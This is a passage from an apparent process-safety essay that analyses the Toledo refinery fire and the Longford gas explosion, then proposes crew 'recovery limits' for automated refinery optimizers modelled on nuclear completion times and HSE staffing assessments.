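The refinery's crude distillation tower sent naphtha to an overhead drum with a capacity of about 15,000 gallons (57 m³), somewhat larger than the drum in the example. Most of the naphtha then went to a hydrotreater, which removes sulfur, and to a gas plant, where an absorber tower used the naphtha to wash sulfur compounds out of gas. The treated gas flowed to a mix drum, which supplied fuel gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers and normally held almost no liquid.

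On the evening of the 19th, a board operator partly closed a valve that drained water from the overhead drum, to send more water to another unit. About six weeks earlier, the refinery had installed a new water gauge on the drum under management of change. A reading of 69% on this gauge meant that water was spilling into the naphtha, compared with 100% on the old one, and nobody had told the operators about the difference.

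The water upset the gas plant and raised the pressure in the pipes leading to the hydrotreater. Soon after 7 a.m., a relief valve there began opening and closing so violently that the pipe shook. One operator radioed, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." Operators in the field asked to bypass that section, but by the time they got permission, a leak had cut off access to the bypass valve. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off. About 64,000 pounds of naphtha escaped but did not ignite. Staff shut down the hydrotreater and bypassed the gas plant.

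The crude tower kept running, although its naphtha could now leave only through a line to storage that was too small to handle surges. During the day shift, the tower's pressure exceeded the lowest relief valve setting 11 times, and its high-pressure alarm stayed active for about eight hours. In the afternoon, managers and engineers considered shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation, which means stopping the feed and circulating the oil already inside at a lower temperature. They decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarizing the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that anyone passed the meeting's conclusions on to the night shift.

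One board operator normally controlled the crude unit and five other parts of the refinery. The regular operator that night had recently qualified and had worked alone for less than a month. A second operator, with six years' experience, had come in to help. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, told investigators they had "never seen it operate like that".

At 4:56 p.m. one of the board operators began cutting the supply of light crude oil, which produces more naphtha than heavy crude, to reduce the flow into the overhead drum. Light crude made up about a third of the tower's feed, and heavy crude replaced all of it within 15 minutes. The sudden change upset the tower, and a surge of vapour condensed into the drum, raising its level from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. At that rate, the high alarm at 68% came only about ten seconds before the next alarm at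 70%.

If the drum overflowed, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit. To prevent this, the board operators opened the valve that sent naphtha to the gas plant, where they planned to store it. They did not know that the day shift had closed the valve at the bottom of the absorber tower. The tower filled until naphtha spilled into the gas bypass line, which led to the mix drum.

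| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:41 | A board operator opens the naphtha valve to the gas plant |
| 5:53 | High-level alarms sound for the absorber tower |
| 6:06 | A board operator shelves these alarms, which hides them temporarily |
| 6:09 | Naphtha starts flowing into the mix drum |
| 6:10 | High-level alarms sound for the mix drum |
| 6:16 | A board operator asks the outside operators to check the mix drum |
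| 6:20 | Naphtha reaches the first furnace, which starts smoking |
| 6:27 | The coordinator orders the whole refinery to shut down |
| 6:32 | The two brothers begin draining the mix drum onto the ground |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites |
| 7:04 | A board operator closes the naphtha valve |

The board operator had told the outside operators to drain the mix drum as fast as they could. Its closed drain to the flare system could carry barely half of the naphtha flowing in, and the operators had no procedure for a high level in the drum. In the past, liquid in the drum had usually been a water-based solution that does not burn. Others on the shift thought it was the same this time, and the brothers may have thought so too. They opened more valves, including one meant only for maintenance.

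### Why 16 minutes were not enough

The alarms on the absorber tower sounded 16 minutes before it overflowed, which is twice as long as the crew in the drum example needs. Closing the naphtha valve would have stopped the flow, but the operators did not work out where the liquid was coming from. A risk analyst who considered only the time available could have counted on them to prevent this overflow.

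They were handling a flood of alarms. The control desk received 3,712 in 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds. Industry guidance commonly treats ten alarms in ten minutes as the most one person can handle, and EEMUA 191 rates more than 100 as clearly excessive. The night shift had up to 281 in ten minutes. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, the path the naphtha was taking. It sounded 22 times in one minute, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

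A day like this may not show up in a monthly average. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood over at least 30 days. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could meet the target even if one crew spent most of a shift in flood. In January and February 2022, the Toledo desk was in flood at most 0.3% of the time.

The CSB asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for individual alarm floods, but the society's *ISA-18 Series of Standards* still lists the 2016 edition. The refinery's new owner has gone further by following up ten-minute periods in which a desk receives too many alarms, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on alarms.

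Experience also mattered. According to the CSB, board operators often qualified for the crude unit with little or no practice in handling upsets, and the refinery had no simulator for the tower. One board operator saw the evening's events as a "normal upset" that he or she thought the crew could control. After months of routine running, a new operator has little basis for judging whether an upset is ordinary.

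The refinery had already written down two steps that could have helped. According to OSHA's citations, the procedure for bypassing the gas plant required the naphtha valve to stay closed, and a document on the gas plant's safe operating limits required staff to check that the absorber tower's bottom valve was open. The crew did neither that evening. A correct limit or procedure can still fail if people cannot find it, remember it or see that it applies.

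Earlier reviews had left the crew with too much to do. In 2016 a design team removed a planned safeguard that would have closed the naphtha valve automatically if the level in the absorber tower rose too high. In May 2019 the refinery replaced a manual valve in the gas bypass line with an automatic one. The management of change reviewers considered backflow, found no problem, and recorded that "the process is not changing". Six months later, during another upset, naphtha overflowed through that line into the mix drum.

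In 2019, the crew stopped the naphtha before it reached the furnaces, so people could recover from this kind of overflow. Among other advantages, they had an open valve at the bottom of the absorber tower, which slowed the filling. The later investigation dealt with a plugged pipe elsewhere in the gas plant but led to no new automatic protection against the overflow.

In March 2023, OSHA cited BP for failing to train operators properly on liquid in the mix drum, among other things. It also sent BP a letter about the refinery's rotation of operators among several jobs, which could leave them with less expertise on any one unit during an upset. No OSHA standard covered this, so the agency could only recommend that BP study the problem. The federal rule requires employers to train their operators but sets no minimum level of practice for the people on shift.

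The crude tower at Toledo had been exceeding its pressure limits since the morning, so Toledo is not an example of a plant that became unrecoverable while inside all its limits. It is better evidence of how unreliable the response to a crossed limit can be when it depends entirely on an overloaded crew.

### Cold steel at Longford

The crew at Toledo had only minutes to understand an unfamiliar situation, which was not long enough. The crew at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, had about four hours on 25 September 1998 and still did not have enough time.

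The plant used warm oil to heat some of its equipment. When the pumps that circulated the oil stopped, a heat exchanger that normally ran at around 100 °C cooled to about −48 °C, and ice formed on the outside. Steel this cold can be brittle enough to shatter. The operators eventually got the warm oil flowing again, which would normally have been the right response. The sudden heat cracked the exchanger, and the escaping gas and liquid ignited. Two workers died and eight were injured, and most of the state of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

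The royal commission into the accident reported in 1999 that neither the operators nor their supervisors had known how dangerous the loss of warm oil was. It blamed their training and found that no current procedure covered the situation. Esso had also moved its engineers from the site to Melbourne several years earlier, so the crew had less expert help nearby.

The imaginary reactor's low safe limit guards against the same danger by forbidding high pressure while the steel is cold. That limit would have helped at Longford only if someone had applied it to this exchanger and taught the crew what to do after the exchanger crossed it. The safest response was to leave the exchanger alone and let it warm slowly, which is hard to recognise for someone who has only ever seen it hot. More time to respond would have made little difference to people who didn't know that restoring the flow was the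 dangerous step.

### Does automation erode the skill it relies on?

Neither accident involved a learned optimizer. The crews at Toledo and Longford were short of knowledge and practice even though people ran those plants every day with conventional controls. An optimizer could make the problem worse by taking over more of the daily work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they regard people as unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever they could not automate. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose the skill to do so. When the automation fails, something unusual is probably happening, so operators whose skills have declined need more skill than they would in normal running.

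Bainbridge applied this to knowledge as well as manual skill. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they also need to know what it is currently doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only watched a screen may need that much time to understand the process during an emergency. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

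The imaginary reactor could have this problem if its quench valve slowly became blocked. An optimizer might lower the heater's output a little each day to keep the temperature at 365 °C. The crew would see a steady temperature until the heater could go no lower. An operator controlling the heater manually would have made each adjustment and might have wondered why the reactor kept needing less heat.

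Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant have skills from years of running it by hand, which their successors will lack. Early trials of an optimizer may therefore overstate how well operators could take over from it. The operators at ENEOS Materials had run their tower by hand before the software took over, so they could probably still do so during its first year. A one-year trial cannot show whether someone hired ten years later could.

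*Ironies of Automation* argues from research on human skill and does not measure how quickly refinery operators lose their skills. Its recommendations include letting operators take manual control briefly each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, but they can teach general ways of working through a problem.

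An optimizer that prevents upsets might still make a plant safer overall. Suppose a crew faces ten upsets a year and mishandles one in a hundred. An optimizer reduces the upsets to two, but the crew gets so little practice that it now mishandles one in ten:

without the optimizer: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 mishandled upsets a year

with the optimizer: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 mishandled upsets a year

The plant now has fewer upsets but is twice as likely to have one that the crew mishandles. If the crew mishandled only one upset in 25, the figure would be 0.08, and the optimizer would have made the plant slightly safer. A company that knows only how many upsets its optimizer has prevented cannot tell whether the plant has become safer or less safe.

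### Could automatic shutdown replace manual recovery?

Engineers might reasonably answer that a plant should not depend on the crew. If the drum had an independent trip at 88% that closed the inlet valve within ten seconds, even the faster flow of 160 m³ an hour would add less than half a cubic metre, or about 1.1% of the drum, and the level would stop at about 89%. The trip would work in all four states in the table, whether the crew needed eight minutes or thirteen.

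The Toledo investigation supports this view. The CSB warns companies against relying unrealistically on human intervention, and describes stop-work authority as a last resort because an individual has to speak up against a group during a crisis. The refinery had automatic trips on its furnaces, but these could act only after naphtha had entered the fuel gas. The safeguard that the design team removed in 2016 would have acted much earlier and very likely saved the two men.

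Since the fire, the new owner has restricted how far the naphtha valve can open, cutting its maximum flow from about 30,000 barrels a day to 10,000, so the absorber tower would take roughly three times as long to fill at full flow. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024) on overfilling, the owner has also added engineered safeguards in the crude unit and gas plant that do not rely solely on people, but the refinery's other vessels still needed attention in December 2024. Such work can be extensive. After Texas City, ExxonMobil checked about 500 pressure vessels for overfilling risk and found that 30% needed some further protection.

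For a fast, well-understood danger such as an overfilling drum, the case for an automatic trip is very strong. It is weaker as a reason to stop caring whether people can recover the plant, because a trip in one unit can upset others. In the drum example, closing the inlet does not make the liquid disappear. If the vessel upstream has room for 10 m³ and cannot send its contents anywhere else, it fills in:

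10 / 160 = 0.0625 hours = 3.75 minutes

At Toledo, shutting down the hydrotreater that morning was the right response to a serious leak, but it left the crude tower without its usual outlets and led to a day of instability. If an automatic safeguard had closed the naphtha valve that evening, the overhead drum would probably have overflowed toward the compressor and shut down another unit. That would have been far better than a fatal fire, but an already overloaded crew would have had to handle one more upset.

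Engineers could link the trips so that the upstream units stop too. If they linked enough of them, the failure of any one part would shut down the entire refinery, which is expensive and risky to restart. People would still have to look after the plant once it had stopped, as the explosion during standby at Torrance showed.

Stopping the crude tower early was the most useful thing the crew at Toledo could have done. The CSB recommended that the refinery decide in advance when an upset has become too difficult to manage. After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure that requires operators to shut the tower down or put it on circulation under certain conditions, including prolonged high pressure. The CSB judged that following it would have stopped the tower before noon on the day of the fire. *Board Action Report* (Messer, 2025) records that the CSB accepted the owner's policy changes and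 closed the recommendation in May 2025.

With a rule like this, the crew need only recognise that the pressure has been too high for too long, without having to work out why while hundreds of alarms are sounding. But the rule takes effect only once an upset is under way. Until then, an optimizer could keep the drum at 75% with an inflow of 160 m³ an hour, which would leave the crew two and a quarter minutes when they need eight.

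## How could recoverability be written into the existing regimes?

Some regulators already compare the time a crew has with the time it needs. American nuclear inspectors do so when a plant relies on people in place of fire barriers, and HSE expects British chemical sites to make a similar comparison when they change staffing. Nuclear plants may also run in a weakened condition only for a limited time. A refinery could borrow from all of these without a new law, because OSHA's rule lets employers set more limits than it requires.

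### Completion times at nuclear plants

The licence of an American nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which are limits that the owner cannot change without approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires an owner who cannot meet a "limiting condition for operation" to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. The NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, gives each remedy a completion time. That time normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet the condition.

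For example, if the coolant's pressure, temperature or flow leaves its limits while the reactor is producing power, the crew have two hours to bring it back. If they fail, they have six more hours to reduce the reactor's power to 5% or less. If the coolant system heats up or cools down too fast during operation, the crew have 30 minutes to correct the rate. Even if they correct it at once, staff must determine within 72 hours that the system is fit to keep running.

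The specifications also set a default for when a plant breaches a condition that has no listed remedy. The crew must start shutting down within an hour and reach hot standby within seven hours. A refinery could adopt a similar default for states its procedures do not cover, such as the long standby at Torrance.

Many of the conditions concern backup equipment. A plant with one of two pumps out of service is safe until the other pump fails, so the NRC lets it keep running that way for a specified time and then requires a safer mode of operation. A crew that could not recover in time resembles a missing backup, since it does no harm until something else goes wrong. The same rule would therefore suit a refinery unit that an optimizer has moved to a state from which its crew could not recover in time.

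The federal rule goes further and requires a limiting condition for each variable that serves as a starting point in certain accident analyses. If refineries did this, the drum in the earlier example would need separate limits on its level and inflow, because the crew's 9.6 minutes depended on both.

Of the facilities the rule covers, the most similar to a refinery is a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, which is largely a chemical operation. Where such a plant has a safety limit, its alarm and protective settings must allow "protective action, either automatic or manual" to correct the problem before the plant exceeds the limit. Under the equivalent provision for reactors, only automatic action counts.

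### Showing that people can act in time

NRC's *Item B-17* describes an effort, identified in 1978, to develop a time criterion for operators' safety actions and decide when a plant needs automation instead. The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard on the same problem, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions. An earlier edition set times that a design had to allow before its safety analysis could take credit for an operator's action.

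Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter about fast events. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* advises inspectors that safety systems should keep a facility within its safe operating limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators. By that standard, all four states of the drum would need an automatic trip.

NRC's most detailed guidance on evidence comes from fire protection. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables for safety equipment and its backups. NRC then required plants to separate safety equipment from its backups, but some plants instead relied on operators to work the equipment by hand, without getting the agency's approval. NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007, helps agency staff decide whether to accept these arrangements.

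The guidance distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. To show that it is reliable, the plant must also have grounds to expect that different crews would succeed under varying conditions. The evidence includes:

- a calculation of the time from the first cue, such as an alarm, to the harmful consequence
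- an estimate of the time needed to diagnose the problem, travel to the equipment, act and check the result
- a demonstration by at least one randomly selected, established crew with minimum staffing
- extra time for slower crews and for difficulties that a drill may leave out, such as smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve.

The people who would act must also have working instruments, written procedures and no conflicting duties, such as fighting the fire. In 2004, NRC consulted an expert panel, whose results suggested that a plant should have twice the demonstrated time. NRC includes the panel's reasoning as an example but does not require a factor of two.

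If the crew cannot finish in time, the plant can add people, store tools nearby or otherwise change the task, or it can protect the equipment in another way. The NRC recommends repeating the demonstration periodically for complex actions, which also shows whether later changes to the plant have slowed the task.

### Testing a control-room crew

HSE's staffing method, set out in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001), applies the same thinking to chemical plants. It is designed to show when a plant has too few people to detect an incident, diagnose it and recover to a safe state, but it does not calculate the right number of staff.

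The assessment team chooses a set of scenarios, including the worst accidents and smaller upsets that create a heavy workload. For each one, the team records where everyone starts and which process conditions determine the time available. It then works through eight decision trees, with questions such as what happens if the operator misses the first alarm and whether the person coming to help could be busy elsewhere. If an answer reveals a weakness, the plant fails the assessment unless it can show that it has an adequate backup.

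Brabazon and Conlin want evidence for these answers, such as response-time calculations, alarm records and timings from past incidents or live exercises. The team also rates training, fatigue, teamwork and similar matters on ladders that run from poor to best practice. A plant must meet every lower rung before it can claim a higher one.

They recommend repeating the assessment before and after staffing changes, and after changes to control hardware. They count an upgrade to alarm-management software as a control hardware change, and an optimizer seems to belong in the same group. A change should not lower the plant's rating.

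The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) reports that the method is widely used, and adds a ladder for automated plants. It also reports HSE's view that companies should use this method or an equally effective one where they need to show that their staffing is adequate. British sites therefore already have much of what they need to assess recoverability. But a team that assumes the reactor starts at 352 °C learns little about a crew's chances of recovering it from 368 °C, so the assessment would have to include the least favourable states that an optimizer might choose.

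### A recovery limit for the reactor

In the imaginary reactor used earlier, a loss of quench raises the temperature by 2 °C a minute, and the reaction could run away once the thermometer reads 405 °C (410 °C minus 5 °C for instrument error). The limits table shows neither the heating rate nor the 405 °C threshold, so someone choosing a setpoint cannot tell from it how long the crew would have to respond.

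A recovery-time column would supply that figure. Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as the quench stops. If the reactor is at 365 °C:

time available = (405 − 365) / 2 = 20 minutes

A crew then runs the scenario on a simulator, with other alarms sounding as they would in a real upset, and takes ten minutes. Engineers double this to allow for slower crews and unexpected difficulties. The highest temperature that still leaves enough time becomes a new kind of limit, which could be called a recovery limit:

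recovery limit = 405 − (rate of rise × 2 × crew's time)

365 °C = 405 − (2 × 2 × 10)

At the optimizer's present ceiling of 368 °C, the crew would have 18.5 minutes. Recovery from there is feasible but not reliable by this measure. The safe limit would stay at 385 °C, where the crew must already be shutting down. The recovery limit would apply earlier, while everything is still working and the optimizer is setting the operating point.

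The limit depends on both the process and the crew. Suppose the temperature rises faster in proportion to the feed rate.

| Situation | Rise (°C per minute) | Crew's time in drill | Recovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal feed | 2 | 10 minutes | 365 °C |
| 25% more feed | 2.5 | 10 minutes | 355 °C |
| Crew out of practice | 2 | 15 minutes | 345 °C |
| New single-button shutdown | 2 | 6 minutes | 381 °C |

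In the last case, the recovery limit is above the operating limit of 370 °C and no longer restricts the optimizer. This would give the company a financial reason to speed up recovery through better controls or more practice. With 25% more feed, the safe limit should also fall, to 380 °C, because engineers calculated it for the slower rise.

A single number cannot cover every feed rate, so the optimizer needs the limit as a formula. With *F* as the feed relative to normal, the crew's ten minutes doubled to 20, and a rise of 2*F* degrees a minute, the bound is:

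*T* + 40*F* ≤ 405

The optimizer could then run the reactor hotter or feed it more, but would have to trade one against the other. Nuclear plants offer a precedent for limits that change with conditions. Under an optional programme in the model specifications, the NRC lets plants calculate some completion times from risk. Plants must recalculate these times when their configuration changes, or beforehand if the change is planned.

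All of this assumes that the crew notice the quench alarm. If their first warning were a high-temperature alarm at 370 °C, they would have only 17.5 minutes at normal feed, and starting from a lower temperature would not help. The plant would need an earlier or clearer alarm instead.

The entry also needs a response and a completion time. The crew might have one hour to bring the reactor back to 365 °C, with a second qualified operator at the controls until then. If they failed, they would switch off the optimizer and cut the feed.

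An hour above the limit is defensible if the quench rarely fails. Suppose it fails once every ten years, or 87,600 hours. The chance that it fails during any one hour above the limit is then about 1 in 87,600. The chance rises to about 1 in 1,750 if the optimizer spends 50 hours a year above the limit, and to about 1 in 10 if it stays there all year.

### Hazard studies, change reviews and excursion counts

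Wherever a hazard analysis team lists an operator as a safeguard, it could also check whether the smallest permitted crew could recover in time from the worst state that the limits allow. BP already applied such a condition to overfilling vessels. The new check would cover the whole permitted range, including the hottest reactor and the highest feed, instead of just the conditions the team has in mind.

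Management of change could cover states that are inside the recovery limit but unfamiliar to the crew. Suppose every crew has run the reactor at up to 105% of normal feed, and the optimizer finds that running at 358 °C and 110% feed would be more profitable. The recovery limit at that feed is 361 °C, so the move would be within it. But the crew's ten-minute response time was measured in a drill at normal feed, and nobody knows whether they would be as quick at 110%. The optimizer would have to stop at 105% until the crews had practised a loss of quench at the higher rate.

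Similarly, a nuclear plant generally needs a risk assessment before entering an operating mode for which it does not meet a required condition, unless its specifications permit the move. The NRC also reviews control room modifications that affect operators' tasks, timing or workload and could affect safety. Under separate guidance, it screens changes to operator actions for risk and sets the depth of its review accordingly. A refinery could use similar screening to avoid a full review each time an optimizer moves slightly outside familiar operating conditions.

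Plants could then record each time the process crosses a recovery limit, as they do for other excursions. The record would include how long the excursion lasted, because the risk of a quench failure grows with the time spent beyond the limit.

| Addition | Nearest existing practice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery-time column | Nuclear plants document time limits for manual actions; alarm standards include a response time | Adopted for those uses; an inference for a limits table |
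| Question in the hazard analysis | Sites using the method of Brabazon and Conlin test set scenarios | Adopted for staffing; an inference for an optimizer's whole range |
| Recovery limit with a completion time | Nuclear completion times; standard IOW limits | Adopted for other limits; an inference here |
| Change review for unfamiliar states | Brabazon and Conlin recommend reassessment after control-system changes | Proposed for those changes; an inference for an optimizer's moves |
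| Count of entries and hours | API's practice counts excursions beyond safe operating limits | Adopted for those limits; an inference for recovery limits |

An employer could put the recovery limit in its written operating procedures, so that relaxing it would require management of change. But the employer would still choose the limit, whereas a nuclear plant needs the NRC's approval for its limits. A company under pressure to raise production could use a drill time that makes recovery look faster than it would be, and an inspector might not notice.

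### More alarms, slower crews and missing evidence

Recovery limits could add to alarm floods like the one at Toledo, but most would not need an alarm because the optimizer can enforce them as bounds. The plant also needs a recovery limit only where its hazard analysis relies on a person. If 60 of a unit's 400 limits meet that test, and the crew would have ample time anywhere in the operating range for 45 of those, the unit needs 15 recovery limits.

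The objection still holds for disturbances that push the process past a recovery limit, because someone then has to know that the process has crossed it. Brabazon and Conlin list nuisance alarms among the distractions that can make operators miss a real alarm, so a badly designed recovery alarm could make recovery less likely. Each limit also needs upkeep. One nuclear plant's evaluation of its manual actions in a fire, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long, and refineries already struggle to maintain their integrity operating windows.

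Differences between crews are harder to handle. Suppose five crews run the quench drill and take 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 minutes. Two of them exceed the average of 11 minutes. If the plant tests only the fastest crew and doubles its time, it allows 16 minutes, which leaves the slowest crew no extra time if a door is locked or someone misses an alarm.

It would be better for the plant to set one limit based on its slowest qualified crew, and help that crew improve, than to set a separate limit for each shift. Separate limits would range from 341 °C for the slowest crew to 373 °C for the fastest, so production would depend on who was at work, and crews would feel pressure to report quick times. Even with a single limit, a crew may be quicker when it knows it is being timed than at four in the morning, and a recovery limit can allow for such differences only roughly. Brabazon and Conlin warn assessors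 against overconfidence here, since failing only once in 1,000 attempts at a complex task would be exceptional.

The most serious objection is that none of these precedents tested a recovery limit on a refinery optimizer. Brabazon and Conlin tried their method at working chemical sites, but they covered only a sample of scenarios and did not measure whether it prevented accidents. The NRC warns that its own approach may not work for complex actions when the time available is tens of minutes at most, and many refinery upsets leave no more than that. Having enough time also does not guarantee recovery, as the overflow at Toledo showed.

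A refinery could gather some of the missing evidence before relying on such limits. It could calculate them for a year without enforcing them, then compare the predicted times with real upsets and unannounced drills. To be 95% confident that crews recover at least 95% of the time, it would need 59 drills in a row without a failure (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), or about 12 for each of five crews. That many drills is realistic on a simulator, but the result would apply only to the faults in the drills.

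If crews often failed the drills, the plant would have good reason to install an automatic trip. Even if they nearly always succeeded, the drills would not show that the recovery limit works for unforeseen faults, which are the ones most likely to need a person. For those faults, the limit is at best a precaution that gives the crew more time to think.
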